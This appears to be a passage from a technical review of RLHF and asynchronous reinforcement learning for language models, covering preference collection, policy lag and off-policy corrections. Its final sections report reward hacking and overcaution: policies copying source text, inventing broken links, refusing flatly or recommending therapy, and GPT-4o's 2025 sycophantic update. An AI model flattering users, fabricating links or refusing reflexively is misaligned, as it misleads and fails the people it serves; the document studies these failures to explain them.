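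For each prompt, the update uses a pair of responses $Y$ and $Y'$, and multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(Y \mid x)$ by

$$p(Y \succ Y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \nu$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted preference and $\nu$ a small positive constant. The same pair also enters in reverse order. If $p = 0.7$ and $\nu = 0$, the better response gets a multiplier of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With $\nu = 0.05$, they become +0.25 and −0.15. A separate penalty keeps the policy's token probabilities near those of an anchor, whose weights are a moving average of the policy's own past weights. The reference point thus follows the policy continuously, where Ackermann and colleagues move it in jumps.

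The constant $\nu$, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, prevented performance from dropping steeply after an initial rise. Lowering the learning rate delayed the drop, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

The paper presents the nudge as a practical fix. If the responses were ordinary samples from the current policy, the constant would act like a baseline and have no effect on average. It has an effect here because the system samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step and then picks some pairs for their extreme scores. The nudge therefore moves probability towards text that the policy already tends to write. This may offset the danger seen in offline DPO, where lowering the probability of rejected responses raised the probability of text that nobody had compared.

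A reward model lets the policy learn from many more pairs than the rater compares. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses, and the rater compares two of them. After adjusting the reward model, the system updates the policy on the compared pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores, each in both orders. It then does the same for 64 new prompts without asking the rater, using two pairs per prompt. The policy therefore gets 512 ordered pairs from the rater's 64 choices. Without a reward model, an update can use only the compared pairs, which probably explains much of why the best such variant improved only somewhat on one-off collection.

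### The size of the gain

The researchers measured performance on 1,000 held-out prompts as the average probability that the rater prefers the trained policy's response to the supervised model's. Uncertainty-guided collection with fewer than 20,000 choices matched one-off collection with 200,000. Continuous and periodic collection did much better than one-off collection but worse than uncertainty-guided collection.

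This is the strongest evidence in the section that the source of the comparisons can matter more than their number. It doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's accuracy, because the continuous methods also choose informative pairs for the policy update and adjust the policy more gradually. The researchers developed each method by trial and error and left out some details needed to repeat the work. However, they gave one-off collection an advantage by choosing its best checkpoint on separate test prompts.

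The paper also projects that a million choices would match a billion collected in one go, a gain of 1,000 times. Nobody has run either experiment. The projection fits a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ choices,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method, and extends both curves. Two methods have equal win rates where their values of $(n/a)^{-b}$ are equal, so the number of one-off choices needed grows as a power of the number of guided ones. Going from a match of 20,000 with 200,000 to a match of a million with a billion requires a power of about 2.2. At 1.8, a million guided choices would match about 230 million, and the gain would be 230 times instead of 1,000. The measured range ends at 200,000 choices, 5,000 times short of a billion, and small errors in $b$ become very large over that distance.

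The curve also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% with enough choices, even for a reward model fitted only to the supervised model's responses. Ackermann and colleagues' argument suggests that the win rate from one-off collection might level off below 100%. In that case, no number of one-off choices would catch up, and a ratio between the two would be meaningless.

### Choosing which pairs to label

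In continuous collection, the rater compares two of the 16 responses chosen at random, while uncertainty-guided collection uses the pair whose comparison should improve the reward model most. To find that pair, the researchers add 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights. The networks make similar predictions where the choices collected so far make the preference clear, and different predictions elsewhere. The system selects the pair for which their predicted preferences vary most.

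Variance among the networks' predictions is a better sign of an informative pair than an average prediction near 50%. If all the networks predict 50%, they agree that the responses are about equally good, and the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is also 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and one choice would show which half is closer to the truth. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

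Optimistic exploration instead changes the scores, so that the policy itself is more likely to write unfamiliar responses. Some methods add a bonus to the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) - \kappa \max_{\pi} J(\pi, r)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual preference loss, $J$ is the expected score minus the KL penalty, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the bonus. The reward model should fit the known choices and give high scores where those choices don't determine the score.

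Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus doesn't work as intended. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the maximum of $J$ for a prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$. This term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as in the derivation of DPO, so the preference loss doesn't depend on it. Training can then increase the bonus by raising every score for a prompt equally, and the optimal policy stays the same as without the bonus. The argument holds as long as nothing else fixes the overall level of the scores. For several other measures of divergence, the paper shows that the bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

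The paper's own bonus gives a larger boost to responses that the reference policy rarely writes. The researchers report that it generally improves on iterative training without a bonus, and that its best variant beats several earlier bonus methods. Rarity is an imperfect substitute for uncertainty because a response can also be rare because it is bad. Raising the scores of unfamiliar responses also steers the policy toward those the reward model judges least reliably, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent. This can help only if a rater soon compares those responses.

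Li, Oh and Li prefer bonuses partly because they think estimating uncertainty directly takes too much computation for large language models. The 100 extra networks in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* increased the number of parameters by well under 5%, so the added size is no obstacle, at least for a model with 9 billion parameters.

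## Measurements from large asynchronous training systems

Most recent measurements of policy lag come from training on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program checks each answer. The findings about sampling also apply to training with a reward model, but the findings about quality don't, because these runs can't show whether the extra updates that lag allows would lead a policy to exploit a reward model's errors.

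### How far the sampler may fall behind

*RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system that Apple runs on Google's TPU chips. Its operators set how often the generating machines load new weights (every $j$-th version) and how old a response can be before the trainer rejects it (about $k$ versions). The researchers trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competitive programming problems with $j=16$, and compared $k=16$ with $k=32$. An average step took 75 seconds with $k=16$ and 45 seconds with $k=32$, while the reward rose by similar amounts per step. Setting $k=32$ therefore allowed 1.67 times as many updates per hour, which would be worthwhile unless each update became at least 40% less useful.

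The size of that saving depends on how the two limits interact. If new weights arrive every 16 versions and the trainer accepts no responses older than 16 versions, all leftover responses expire at each reload and the trainer has to wait for new ones. At $k=32$, it can keep training on the previous set. Measured in reloads, this is roughly the difference between a lag of zero and a lag of one, where the saving is also largest under Lu and colleagues' bound.

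The result doesn't hold for every workload. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten samples, more lag slowed learning per step and made the reward level off later. Zhou and colleagues recommend trial runs before each full experiment.

*COPC* compares asynchronous training with fully synchronous training. On mathematics problems where the model could use tools, a synchronous PPO step took 411 seconds and an asynchronous one took 237. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the times were 213 and 125 seconds. Asynchronous steps were about 1.7 times as fast in both cases. With the paper's own correction, raising the lag from 8 to 64 updates made little difference to final accuracy on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

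### Why two programs disagree

The samples also depend on the software that produces them. Zhou and colleagues trace the rounding differences between generation and training to two causes. The generating program and the trainer split the model across processors differently, so they add partial sums in different orders. The trainer also has to save intermediate results to compute gradients, while the generating program can merge several operations into one and skip the rounding between them.

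The remedy in *RLAX* is to keep a copy of the old weights in the trainer and recompute the old probabilities there. Hu and colleagues warn against such recomputation, but *RLAX* also changes the trainer so that its operations match those of the generating program more closely. The trainer stops saving most intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. This change added less than 10% to total running time, because generation was the bottleneck. Without the remedy, the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities spiked sharply, and the spikes coincided with unstable learning.

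Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of different software and outdated weights separately. They ran the trainer's program with the sampler's weights, which let them split the logarithm of each importance ratio into one term for the trainer's newer weights and one for its different software.

The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models for 40 updates on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In some runs, the sampler received new weights after every update but rounded them to 8 bits. In others, the sampler used 16 bits and kept its initial weights throughout, so the lag grew with every update.

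With the 8-bit sampler, the software term stayed near 0.02 per token throughout. With the outdated sampler, it stayed below 0.001, while the term for newer weights grew about a hundredfold. The software error biases every update by about the same amount. But the error from outdated weights comes from the trainer's own updates, so any bias it causes can move the policy further from the sampler and make the next error larger.

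To see the fixed kind of bias, suppose there are only two tokens, and the sampler gives the first a probability of 52% while the trainer gives it 50%. If every continuation has an advantage of +1, neither token is better, so the update should have no effect on average. But the sampler picks the first token slightly more often than the trainer would, so the average gradient for that token's raw score is $0.52-0.50=0.02$, which pushes the score up. Score centering removes this bias by subtracting the log-probability gradient averaged over the sampler's distribution.

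The table shows final accuracy on test puzzles for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler, always up to date | 16-bit sampler, never updated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights truncated at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

On-policy training reached 46.5%. Score centering alone therefore made up for the 8-bit rounding, but it did worse than importance weights when the sampler was out of date. With the out-of-date sampler, both corrections together recovered only about 60% of the on-policy gain. A correction that works for a software mismatch therefore may not work for lag.

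### When importance weights stop working

On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncated importance weights worked with the outdated sampler for about ten updates and then failed. Li and colleagues found that the effective sample size fell below half of the batch at update 11, when the trained policy also began to move away from the policies produced by on-policy training. By update 30, the KL divergence from them was 152 times the usual divergence between two separate on-policy runs. The model's accuracy fell from 33.4% before training to 0.5% at the end, whereas on-policy training reached 57.6%.

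The average log-ratio made the drop in effective share look smaller than it was. At update 11 the average was only −0.15. If the log-ratios had been normally distributed, the effective share would have been $e^{2 \times (-0.15)} = 74\%$, and it would have fallen to one half only at an average of −0.35. The actual share was lower because a few tokens had very large ratios.

The eleven-update limit depends on the learning rate. In runs on the smaller model with half the learning rate, the policy took about twice as many updates to move equally far. The product of learning rate and number of updates predicted the movement, so a lag that is safe in one run can ruin training in another. The effective sample size directly reflects how far the policy has moved, which makes it a better warning sign than the lag.

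Li and colleagues' method combines PPO's clip with a form of score centering and sends new weights to the sampler when the effective share falls below one half. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each of three runs needed only one such reload, at updates 20, 35 and 36, and the average accuracy reached 51.9%. Without the reload, two of the three runs ended below the model's initial accuracy.

The KL divergence measured on the sampler's responses stayed normal in those two runs. The failed policies had learned to write tokens to which the initial policy gave a probability below 0.1%, so the old responses hardly ever contained them. Any measurement on old responses can miss this problem, as can any correction that only reweights them. Detecting it required responses from the current policy.

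### What PPO's clip compares

PPO's clip can limit the effect of lag only if its ratio compares the current policy with the one that sampled the response. If the ratio instead uses the trainer's weights from just before the batch, it starts at 1 for every response, however old, and the clip limits only how far the policy moves during that batch.

Li and colleagues found that PPO with the trainer's recent weights as the reference ended at 0% accuracy on the smaller model when the sampler was out of date. PPO without the clip also ended at 0%. Decoupled PPO avoids the problem by multiplying the clipped term by the ratio between the recent policy and the behaviour policy, which the first version leaves out.

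Their evidence that using the sampler's weights as the reference solves the problem is less direct, because they tested it only as part of their own method, which also centres the gradient. Their PPO runs also made four updates per batch, while their own method made one, so the gap between the two isn't due to the reference alone. The mechanism still follows from the definition of the ratio.

### Recovering the missing old probabilities

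Separating software effects from lag requires old probabilities that an asynchronous trainer may no longer be able to compute. Guan and colleagues measured the memory and time needed to recover them using saved snapshots. Saving the snapshots took 40 GB of ordinary memory and added 25 seconds for a 4-billion-parameter model, and took 76 GB and added 150 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

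Running a second copy of the model to compute the old probabilities during training saves time only if the hardware is split to suit the workload. With one part of the hardware for the copy and two for the trainer, the work took 284 seconds instead of 305. With a one-to-three split, it took 254 seconds instead of 237, because the trainer finished early and had to wait for the copy.

A cheaper approach replaces the old policy with a moving average of the trainer's weights, as Hilton and colleagues did for video games. Guan and colleagues match the decay rate to the expected maximum lag $W$:

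$$\beta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{W}{W+2}, \qquad \text{average age} = \frac{\beta_{\text{avg}}}{1-\beta_{\text{avg}}} = \frac{W}{2}$$

For a maximum lag of three versions, the decay rate is 0.6 and the average is 1.5 versions old, halfway between the newest and oldest possible samples. If the limits on the two ratios exclude more than 10% of tokens from the update, the system resets the average to the current weights. In a test without resets, the average fell so far behind that the limits excluded most tokens late in training.

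The researchers trained both models on customer service tasks that involve using tools, with a lag of at most three versions. The table shows success rates averaged over five groups of tasks.

| Proximal policy | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever recent version is available | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Interpolation between old and current probabilities | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Moving average with resets | 42.6% | 46.9% |
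| Exact old policy from snapshots | 44.2% | 47.8% |

Interpolation gave almost no improvement on the smaller model, as expected from the proof that it only moves the clip range. The moving average recovered about two thirds of the benefit of exact probabilities on the smaller model and five sixths on the larger one, adding 8 seconds and 34 seconds respectively. A maximum lag of three is small, though, and the researchers warn that the approximation may become unreliable at very large lags.

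### Keeping the ratios

Methods that keep importance ratios differ mainly in which tokens they exclude or weaken. *COPC* weights a token by its exact ratio if the ratio lies within a fixed range, and by zero otherwise. Unlike PPO's clip, this rule ignores the sign of the advantage, so it also removes very large ratios on tokens with negative advantages. *COPC* combines this mask with the advantages corrected for outdated continuations. Any fixed range excludes too many tokens where the policy is naturally uncertain, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues' entropy-scaled limit addresses.

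The comparison below used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for search. The mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the search scores are averages over seven.

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Decoupled PPO | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| *COPC*'s mask with ordinary advantages | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| *COPC*'s mask with corrected advantages | 50.3% | 44.6% |

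The mask alone did no better than decoupled PPO. Correcting the advantages added 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search. In the search runs, training with the mask alone deteriorated sharply towards the end, and most of the other asynchronous methods also deteriorated late.

Experiments at lags of 8, 12 and 16 confirmed that the two corrections interact. Allowing a wider range of ratios in the advantage calculation improved accuracy when the mask was narrow but reduced it when the mask was wide. Many combinations still worked well, and the researchers used one pair of settings for both tasks.

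### Dropping the ratios

Other researchers argue that old samples don't need importance weights at all. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but measure the penalty from the behaviour policy instead of a fixed reference policy. The formula then says how much more or less likely each old response should become. Their method, OAPL, trains the policy to match that target by minimising

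$$\sum_i \Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\mu(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r_i - \hat V\big)\Big)^2, \qquad \hat V = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt. Suppose the behaviour policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\hat V$ is 0.86 for a large group. The target log-ratio for a correct response is $(1-0.86)/0.1 \approx 1.4$, which makes it four times as likely. The target for a wrong response is −8.6, or about 5,500 times less likely.

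The gradient of OAPL's loss shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the target, so further updates on the same responses do little. A policy gradient has no built-in stopping point of this kind. OAPL's loss still needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, but only to measure how far the current policy is from the behaviour policy. For the 200-token response with an exact importance weight of 52, the penalty uses only the logarithm of that weight, about 4.

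For mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and updated the sampler every 50 iterations. OAPL scored higher than GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition problems, even though GRPO's samples were at most one iteration old. OAPL also kept more variety in its responses and still learned steadily when the sampler was updated every 100 iterations.

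A more extreme test used a 14-billion-parameter model for programming. The researchers generated responses to the whole training set, trained on them for about 400 updates without refreshing the sampler, then generated new responses to 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes. The resulting model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Other choices may explain part of this difference, since the researchers removed problems that the initial model never solved and reported the best of four checkpoints on the test benchmark.

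### Why the objective has to be cautious

The formula behind OAPL doesn't fully explain its success. Ritter and colleagues used two values of $\beta$ in practice, a large one for computing $\hat V$ and a much smaller one in the squared loss. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, offer an explanation. For a fixed set of advantages $A$, they show that the objective's optimum satisfies

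$$\log \rho^* + \tau \rho^* = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

where $\rho^*$ is a response's target probability divided by its old probability, and $\tau$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. If $\tau = 0$, the target is the usual exponential one. If $\tau$ is positive, the second term absorbs part of a large advantage, so the best responses gain less. The paper calls this pessimism. If $\tau$ is negative, they gain even more than under the exponential formula, and small errors in the advantage can change the target enormously.

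With a single $\beta$, OAPL is meant to give $\tau = 0$, but it doesn't. $\hat V$ is estimated from a small group of responses, so a response's advantage varies with the others in its group. Averaging the advantages over groups before taking the exponential gives a smaller total than averaging afterwards, and this shortfall makes $\tau$ negative. Using a larger $\beta$ for $\hat V$ lowers $\hat V$ towards the group's average reward, which raises all the advantages and pushes $\tau$ back up. Adding the same constant to every advantage changes the policy that OAPL trains towards, whereas in an ordinary policy gradient it wouldn't change the average update.

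Sakhi and colleagues therefore use one $\beta$ and set the advantage to $r_i - \bar r + \beta$, which guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1. In the example of a problem that the old policy solves a quarter of the time, $\beta = 0.1$ gives advantages of 0.85 and −0.15. The target then solves the problem 88% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the exponential target. The remaining 12% keeps some variety in the responses, which is useful if the few sampled answers were misleading.

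The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. At a lag of 32, the version with the new advantage stayed stable at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL with a single $\beta$ became unstable at the small values. The new version was also more stable at lags of 128 and 256. These results support the explanation of why the single-$\beta$ version fails, but they don't show that the new advantage works better than the two values of $\beta$ that OAPL uses in practice.

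OAPL penalizes distance from the behaviour policy, which changes each time the sampler receives new weights, and Ritter and colleagues used no penalty for distance from the initial model. This suits problems with checkable answers. But if the same objective were used for RLHF, nothing in it would keep the policy near the responses that the reward model was trained on.

### How reliable the comparisons are

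Small mistakes in an experiment can decide which method appears to tolerate lag better. Pan (2026) documents this in *Probe the Harness* with his own work on SAN, a method that needs no probabilities from the sampler. SAN reduces the weight of tokens that the current policy finds more surprising than the response's average token. In his first experiments, SAN beat both PPO and truncated importance weights. He then checked the scripts and logs line by line and found four problems, each in a different layer of the experimental setup.

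| Layer | Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for PPO's ratio | The trainer computed the "old" probabilities with its current weights | Every ratio was 1, so the clip never acted |
| Settings for each run | A script discarded the data order chosen for the truncated-weights runs | Three supposedly different runs used the same data order |
| Choice of training batch | A queue of old responses supplied the same batch for the first 33 updates | Truncated weights later failed completely |
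| Loss function | Two variants of SAN divided by different quantities than the paper's draft described | The scores stood, but comparisons between variants tested two changes at once |

His detailed experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With the sampler refreshed every 96 training updates, the supposed PPO runs ended at 10% to 28% accuracy, while a variant of SAN reached 75% to 77%. The PPO runs had a more extreme version of the flaw that Li and colleagues describe. Because they made only one update per batch, the policy in the ratio's denominator was identical to the one in the numerator. According to the logs, the clip affected exactly 0% of tokens in all 21 runs with an outdated sampler, even as the KL divergence between sampler and trainer reached 7 to 9 per token. Runs that used truncated weights based on the sampler's recorded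 probabilities reached 76% to 79%, about the same as SAN.

The flawed runs still show how training performs with no correction. When the sampler was refreshed every 64 training updates, they ended at 74% to 78%, only slightly below the 76% to 81% reached with truncated weights. Increasing the interval to 96 caused the collapse. Uncorrected training can therefore look safe at a lag not much shorter than one at which it fails, so a comparison of methods at one lag is weak evidence of how they compare at a longer one.

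Repeating the batch had an even larger effect. In a separate single-processor setup with a lag of 32, truncated weights ended with an average reward of zero in four runs. When each update received a new batch of the same age, the reward rose to 0.70 and accuracy on unseen problems rose to about 68%. SAN reached 75% to 77%, so it still led by 7 to 10 points in this setup. The two setups differ in learning rate, batch size, KL penalty and other respects, and Pan hasn't determined which difference explains the lead.

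His checks include recording the ratio to the sampler's probabilities, counting the distinct batches and comparing each loss with its written formula on a fixed input. He also recommends finding the point at which a baseline breaks down before comparing another method with it. The evidence for dropping importance weights does not include this last test. Ritter and colleagues compared OAPL at a lag of 50 with GRPO at a lag of one, which shows that OAPL can do well with old samples but not that GRPO's importance weights would have failed on them. Sakhi and colleagues compared only objectives without such weights. *COPC*'s results at a lag of 64 show that a method with ratios can work at similar lags, though on different tasks, so it is still unclear which approach tolerates more lag.

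## Evidence from human raters and deployed products

Experiments with human raters are rarer than those with simulated raters, and harder to interpret because researchers seldom repeat a run and the pool of raters changes over the months of a project. Most of the practical evidence on outdated preference pairs comes from projects in which several things changed at once.

### Labels from the start of training or throughout

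In the best-known early test, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system for robots and Atari games one at a time to see which mattered. A program, not a person, compared the clips, and it always chose the one with the higher true score. In one version, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, when the agent had learned almost nothing. The number of labels stayed the same, at 700 per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game.

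Agents trained on early comparisons alone did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long volleys that repeated the same moves. An agent early in training loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained little evidence that scoring is good.

In the runs with real people, contractors worked at uneven rates, so many of their labels could fall within a short stretch of training and cover only what the agent was doing then. Christiano and colleagues give this as one possible reason human labels often worked only about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

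Ziegler and colleagues made the same comparison with human labels. In the offline version, the original GPT-2 wrote all the summaries that people compared, 60,000 labels' worth. In the online version, people kept comparing new summaries from the current policy, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during the run, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. The number of labels required before the policy wrote its $n$-th training response was

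$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start and $N$ the number at the end. Half of the later labels therefore arrived in the first 29% of the run. The refits came at equal steps in the number of labels, so the last one that could affect the policy came about 77% of the way through. Even this "online" reward model then stayed fixed for about 3,500 updates.

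Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, they preferred the online policies' continuations in 50% and 52% of comparisons. Those tasks needed only about 5,000 labels, which may be why the source of the labels made no difference.

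The summarisation result comes from one run of each kind, and runs varied a lot. A policy trained with 60,000 online labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, so chance can apparently shift a result by ten points or more. The online advantage was 14 to 15 points and appeared on both datasets, so it is credible but still uncertain.

Collecting labels during training also made it harder to check the labellers. The labelling company mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used summaries written by the original model. As the policy changed, it became possible to tell the test questions from the real work. By the time the company identified a careless labeller, some of their choices had often already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would work better to collect comparisons in batches, freezing the reward model after each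 batch, training the policy, and then collecting comparisons on the new policy's responses.

### Weekly rounds

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe such rounds at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two responses at each turn. For helpfulness they picked the better response. For harmlessness they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The comparisons came from three sources:

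| Dataset | What wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial policy | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The initial policy, with an early reward model choosing the best of usually 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies already trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In each round, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy. The newest comparisons were about a week old when the next policy started training. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the researchers gave the crowdworkers several versions at once.

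Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with online data to those trained without it. But the online policies also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment with the same total number of comparisons and the same settings for both policies. One policy's reward model was trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other's on a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons of each kind. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

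This is better evidence than most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which supplies better responses without retraining the policy. The prompts for reinforcement learning came partly from each comparison dataset, so they differed too. The crowdworkers also changed, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved during the project. If so, the online comparisons had better labels as well as newer responses. A cleaner test would have the same people label pairs from the initial and the current policy in the same week.

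Better responses were also harder to judge. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online comparisons. Fresh comparisons give information about the kind of responses the policy now produces, but each label may be less reliable.

Bai and colleagues also split the data they had collected before the online stage in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two models. The models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Because both models were trained on the same kinds of responses, they could share mistakes, so their accuracy may have started to decline earlier.

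Harmlessness training shows the problem with not collecting new comparisons between high-scoring responses. A flat refusal was enough for a high score, and the policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the comparison data. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user mentioned any displeasure. Crowdworkers had always continued the conversation with the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

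Meta worked in similar rounds on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the chat models, describes collecting comparisons in weekly batches, for a total of more than 1.4 million. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Before training each new version, the team collected comparisons on responses from the latest one to keep the reward model accurate. They also included the previous version to check for regressions. The newest pairs therefore came from models one or two versions behind the one being trained. PPO then ran for 200 to 400 iterations of eight updates each, so the policy went through another 1,600 to 3,200 updates while the reward model stayed the same.

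The five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat improved, according to both Meta's reward models and GPT-4 as a judge. The improvement can't be credited to fresh comparisons alone, because the amount of data and the set of prompts also grew and the algorithm changed. The earlier versions used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning on the best of several responses, and PPO was added at the end. GPT-4 preferred the latest version to ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. But human raters, on a different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% and called 31.5% ties, so it won only about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner.

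The Llama 2 team also found reasons to keep old data. When it trained the third version only on responses from the second, the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions solved this, although *Llama 2* gives no figures. The team also kept training the reward models on public comparisons of other models' responses, because it saw no harm from them. These results fit Wolf and colleagues' finding with simulated raters that pooling all rounds works better than using only the newest one.

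### Using a learned reward for a short time

Another way to handle a reward model that becomes less accurate is to stop training before the policy has moved far. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model, describes this approach. For mathematics, code and logic, the company used only verifiable rewards because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training. Retraining those models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

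DeepSeek added general prompts, such as writing tasks, and a learned preference reward for them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage. This stage kept most settings from an earlier one, in which each round of generation supplied 16 updates. If it kept that setting, the 400 steps took 25 rounds of generation, and no response was more than 15 updates old. The short schedule limited how far the policy could move from the reward model's training data.

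The preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, rather than from human raters. It judged each pair of responses four times in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. The company also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. A second reward model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each response labelled safe or unsafe.

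To justify the limit, the report shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This looks like overoptimisation, and DeepSeek attributes it to errors in the reward model. But a drop in programming skill isn't direct evidence that people would like the responses less. A policy might also lose some of that skill by training on other tasks, even if the reward were perfectly accurate. The report doesn't compare different lengths for the last phase, so it doesn't show that 400 steps is the best choice.

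### Raters who prefer the wrong response

Fresh comparisons make a reward model better at predicting what raters choose. If the raters choose badly, it gets better at predicting their mistakes.

In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs, the policies trained with 60,000 online labels, starting directly from GPT-2, copied whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred their output to human-written summaries for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. The labellers liked the first three sentences of the original text even better.

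Copying has an advantage because a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying models accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from the supervised models. But the labellers' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and some labellers probably treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The final evaluation used labellers from the same company with the same instructions, so its win rates could not reveal this problem.

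Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A policy can learn from such choices to invent links. Most false statements take longer to check than the few seconds needed for a link, so raters are likely to miss more of them.

A larger failure of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

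OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

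An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights can have such a large effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.6 above a flattering one, while the user-feedback reward scores the flattering answer 0.8 above the frank one. If user feedback has a weight of $w$ and the primary reward $1-w$, the frank answer's lead is

$$0.6(1-w) - 0.8w = 0.6 - 1.4w$$

The frank answer's reward is 0.04 higher than the flattering answer's at $w = 0.4$ and 0.10 lower at $w = 0.5$. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty is $\beta = 0.05$, then under the optimal policy the frank answer is 2.2 times as likely as the flattering one at $w = 0.4$, and the flattering answer is 7.4 times as likely as the frank one at $w = 0.5$.

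OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The trial was a weak safeguard because thumbs ratings, which are among the measures OpenAI uses in such trials, were also part of the training reward. Raters who had favoured flattery in training would probably favour it again in the trial.

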